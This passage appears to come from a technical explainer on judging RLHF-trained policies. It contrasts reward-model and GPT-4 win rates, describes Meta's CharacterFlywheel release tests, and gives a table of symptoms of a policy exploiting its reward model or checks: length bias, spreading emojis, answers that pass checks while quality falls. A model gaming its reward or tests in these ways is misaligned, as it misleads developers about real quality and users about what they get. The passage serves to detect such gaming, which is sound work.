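The reward model used to train a policy is a poor measure of the result. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with a length penalty had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO when a reward model judged the responses (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when GPT-4 judged the same conversations (58.0% against 71.1%).

*CharacterFlywheel* trains the policy on a pointwise model's scores and adds a pairwise model when measuring the policy's win rate over the previous version. The pairwise model is only a partly independent check. Both models started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors.

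The final test is on users. Meta randomly assigned users to the old or new model for seven days and measured engagement. Based on these tests, the developers switched from online DPO to GRPO, which raised the breadth of engagement by 1.52%. They think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the generated responses.

Version 12 shows why a high reward-model score isn't enough to judge a release. Its win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the user test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. These limits come from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would have to find their own. Engagement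 is also a commercial measure, and a model can hold users' attention without giving them better answers.

A more independent check on a combined run would use a judge from a different model family and have people compare a sample of the responses. If the judges diverge, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain the reward model on comparisons of the new policy's responses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
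|---|---|---|
| The total rises but one source's score falls | Another source dominates the reward | Compare the spread of each source's raw scores within a prompt |
| The pass rate rises but quality falls | Responses exploit the check | Rate the responses that newly pass, and run hidden tests |
| Reward-model scores and length rise together | Length bias | Plot implicit reward against length standardized per prompt |
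| Emojis or stock phrases spread | Biased rewards or copying from earlier turns | Train briefly on cleaned prompts |
| The offline loss improves but fresh responses get worse | Over-optimization | Score new responses from several checkpoints |
| Both responses in a pair become less likely | A pairwise loss that fixes only their difference, or a very low beta | Check the quality of fresh responses before changing the loss |
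| The training reward model's win rate jumps but another judge's falls | The policy exploits the reward model | Have people compare a sample of responses |
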